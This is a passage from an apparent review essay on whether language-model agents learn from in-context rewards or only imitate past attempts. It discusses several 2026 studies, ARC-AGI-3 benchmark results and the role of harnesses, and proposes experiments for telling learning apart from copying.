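In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) reach a more sceptical conclusion. They gave frozen models transcripts of earlier attempts, each followed by its reward, and then falsified the rewards. The tasks were writing short Python programs, where the reward was the share of tests passed, and carrying out school science experiments in ScienceWorld, a text simulation.

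Models that could read their earlier attempts did better than models without a memory. But they did almost as well when the rewards were reversed, so that the best attempts got the worst scores. Making the rewards random or removing them also made little difference. Wang and colleagues' bandit networks, by contrast, did no better than chance without the reward input.

The researchers then measured how often a model wrote a program that matched one in its memory. Without any memory, 16.3 per cent of its programs matched by chance. Showing it the earlier programs without their rewards raised this to 34.3 per cent. Seeing the programs made it repeat even the worst one more often, from 0.7 to 3.1 per cent of the time, and adding the true, low reward only lowered this to 2.5 per cent. Labelling every attempt a failure or telling the model to try something different hardly reduced the copying.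 Moving the best program to the end of the memory, however, raised its repeat rate from 3.0 to 13.2 per cent. The reward did affect what the model wrote, since every shift went in the expected direction, but a program's position in the text had a larger effect.

In another test, six models attempted coding problems with a fixed set of earlier programs in memory. Of 360 combinations of model and problem, 213 showed no improvement over working without memory. True rewards beat both reversed and random ones in only 14. The other 133 improved whether or not the rewards were true, but this group includes ties, so a problem that a model solved perfectly under every reward condition would count as evidence that rewards don't matter.

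Kwon and colleagues conclude that the way language-model agents learn from attempts at a task is closer to learning from examples than to reinforcement learning. Earlier research had found that language models shown labelled examples can do well even if the labels are random. Similarly, Kwon and colleagues found that attempts with their middle parts shuffled helped about as much as intact ones, while attempts at a different task did not.

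This conflicts less with LaMer's results than it seems to, because Kwon and colleagues used models that had not been trained to learn across trials. They say that models with such training may behave differently. Lin and colleagues' model also did poorly before it was trained across trials, and the training improved it even though its memory was still a raw transcript.

The rewards also carried different amounts of information. A programmer can learn from a score of 0.4 that something is wrong, but not what. A player who hits a mine can learn exactly which square to avoid from the observation alone, without the reward. A model that ignores the score may still learn from such consequences. Even the shuffled ScienceWorld transcripts may have preserved some of them, because the shuffling moved actions and states in pairs.

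*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that models do more than copy. On 749 software-engineering tasks, a frozen model succeeded 5.3 per cent of the time without memory and 76.4 per cent with a record of its earlier attempts at the same task, including test feedback. This gain is less impressive because the record included a successful attempt that the model could repeat. In text adventures, the model's average score rose from 18.5 to 45.6 with memory.

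The researchers trained one model to reproduce the recorded attempts, and its success rate without the record rose only from 5.3 to 8.0 per cent. They trained another to reproduce what the frozen model would have done at each point if it had already read the whole record, and this one reached 51.4 per cent. The two results should have been closer if the frozen model had merely been copying. It seems to have used the record to choose better actions than those it contained, although a prompt to reason at length may have helped.

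### Experience that replaces looking

An agent can't copy an old answer if each task in a series is new. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave 109 tasks, in random order, to an agent based on the model Qwen3.5-9B. The tasks came from four settings: a code repository, a suite of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. Tasks within a setting differed but shared files, commands or tables. The researchers scored the agent's first attempts at each task, before it could learn from them, so the scores measure what it carried over from earlier tasks.

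| What changed between tasks | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Weights only | 37.0% |
| Context only | 49.4% |
| Context and weights | 51.6% |

The context contained transcripts of earlier attempts with their feedback, and the weights changed through RL on the agent's own attempts. Another method of updating the weights, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the feedback, reached only 27.1 per cent without the context. In-context adaptation therefore accounted for most of the improvement. RL raised the average further under every method of managing the context, but when added to the best method, it improved the results in only 13 or 14 of 20 runs.

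Rewards mattered here, partly through the harness. In the best version, the harness kept only successful attempts, up to the memory limit. When it also kept failures, success without weight updates fell to 43.5 per cent. Even a model that pays little attention to the scores can benefit if software uses them to choose what it reads. (In the code repository, keeping failures helped slightly.)

With earlier attempts in its context, the agent consulted the apps' documentation less often and surveyed the laboratory less. It had evidently learned something about these settings and no longer needed to look it up. But it also skipped checks whose results depended on the current task. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted its answer without first running a query to test it.

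Adding RL reversed this while keeping the useful shortcuts. In one task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill between four people. An agent with context alone asked each roommate for $31.25 and finished. An agent with updated weights as well calculated the correct $29.75 and read back its requests before submitting. Successes on this task rose from 10 out of 16 attempts to all 16. Memory can thus lead an agent to gather less information, and rewards from later tasks can reverse that. The researchers caution that they haven't shown the extra checks caused the higher success rates.

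The five studies differ in what the agent had to do with its experience, which explains much of their disagreement.

| Study | Outer training across trials | What the agent reads | What it attempts next |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* | Yes | Attempts and reflections | The same task, after a failure |
| Lin and colleagues | Yes | Full transcript | The same task, three times in all |
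| Kwon and colleagues | No | Attempts and scores | The same task |
| Gou and colleagues | No | Attempts and detailed feedback | The same task |
| Mirtaheri and colleagues | No, but some versions update weights between attempts | Attempts and feedback | A different task in the same setting |

### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Players have to play each game to discover how it works and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games.

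The scoring penalises exploration that takes many actions. For each level, it divides the number of actions a person needed by the number the AI needed, and squares the result. If the person needed 10 and the AI 100, the AI gets 1 per cent. The human standard is the second-best of ten first-time players, and an AI earns no bonus for beating it. Only actions that change the game count, so an AI can think for as long as it likes between moves without lowering its score.

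When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, the best language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37 per cent, according to The Decoder. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, gives 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out three months later. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own context management. EconoTimes (2026) gave the same two scores in late October.

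Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the levels. According to ARC Prize, it wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play. This is strong evidence that an agent can learn how an unfamiliar game works without being told the rules, and use what it learns. Astra also has to discover the goal, which AdA received as an input, but it still can't choose whether winning matters.

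The scores don't show how unfamiliar the games were. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and may have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor. In a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before its first move, so it can't have learned them from the consequences of its actions. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older model. The same question arises for Astra, but there is no comparable evidence.

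### The model or the harness?

Astra's two scores differ because of memory. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that it can build on earlier work. Astra scored 38.6 per cent at medium reasoning effort and 62.7 per cent at maximum in the standard harness, and at least 98 per cent at both levels in the other. Some of the extra thinking in the standard harness may therefore have gone into working things out again.

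GPT-5.6 Sol had shown a similar gap. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 7.8 per cent in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action, and 38.3 per cent when OpenAI preserved the reasoning and condensed older context. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims only a threefold gain, so the two scores probably come from different sets of games.

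A harness can also contain knowledge of the task. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on one known game with a hand-built harness, and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar game. The harness's designers had done much of the learning for the known game. François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, therefore rejects harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings open to every user, if companies report the settings and costs.

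For in-context adaptation, the system that adapts is the model together with its memory, as it is for a recurrent network. A harness that only preserves or condenses the model's experience is part of that memory, but one that contains strategies for particular games adds knowledge that the agent didn't acquire by acting.

The deflationary view remains tenable either way, because fixed weights and fixed software still make up a fixed control law. But Astra's memory is much harder to summarise than a bandit player's tally.

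### Telling learning from imitation

The example with the safe and the unknown option suggests a way to test an agent. Researchers could give the options meaningless names, so that nothing the model has read favours either, and show it a transcript in which it has tried the unknown option once, varying only the recorded payout. An agent that learns from consequences should choose the unknown option again after a payout of 1 and the safe one after a payout of 0, while an agent that copies its past actions would choose the unknown option in both cases.

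The same method works when the consequence is an observation rather than a score. In Minesweeper, researchers could give the agent a transcript from a different board, with similar style and moves but mines in different places. If earlier attempts help only by showing what a sensible attempt looks like, this transcript should help as much as the agent's own. If the agent uses what it learned about the board, the wrong transcript should make it avoid safe squares and choose mined ones. Researchers could also test the agent without a transcript to measure how well it does by varied guessing alone.

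A further test would show whether the agent tries an option to gain information. Before its first choice, researchers would tell it how many trials remain. The unknown option is worth trying with two trials left but not with one, so an agent that always or never tries it is following a habit. An agent that tries it only when a later trial could benefit, and abandons it after a 0, is giving up expected reward to gain information and then using that information.
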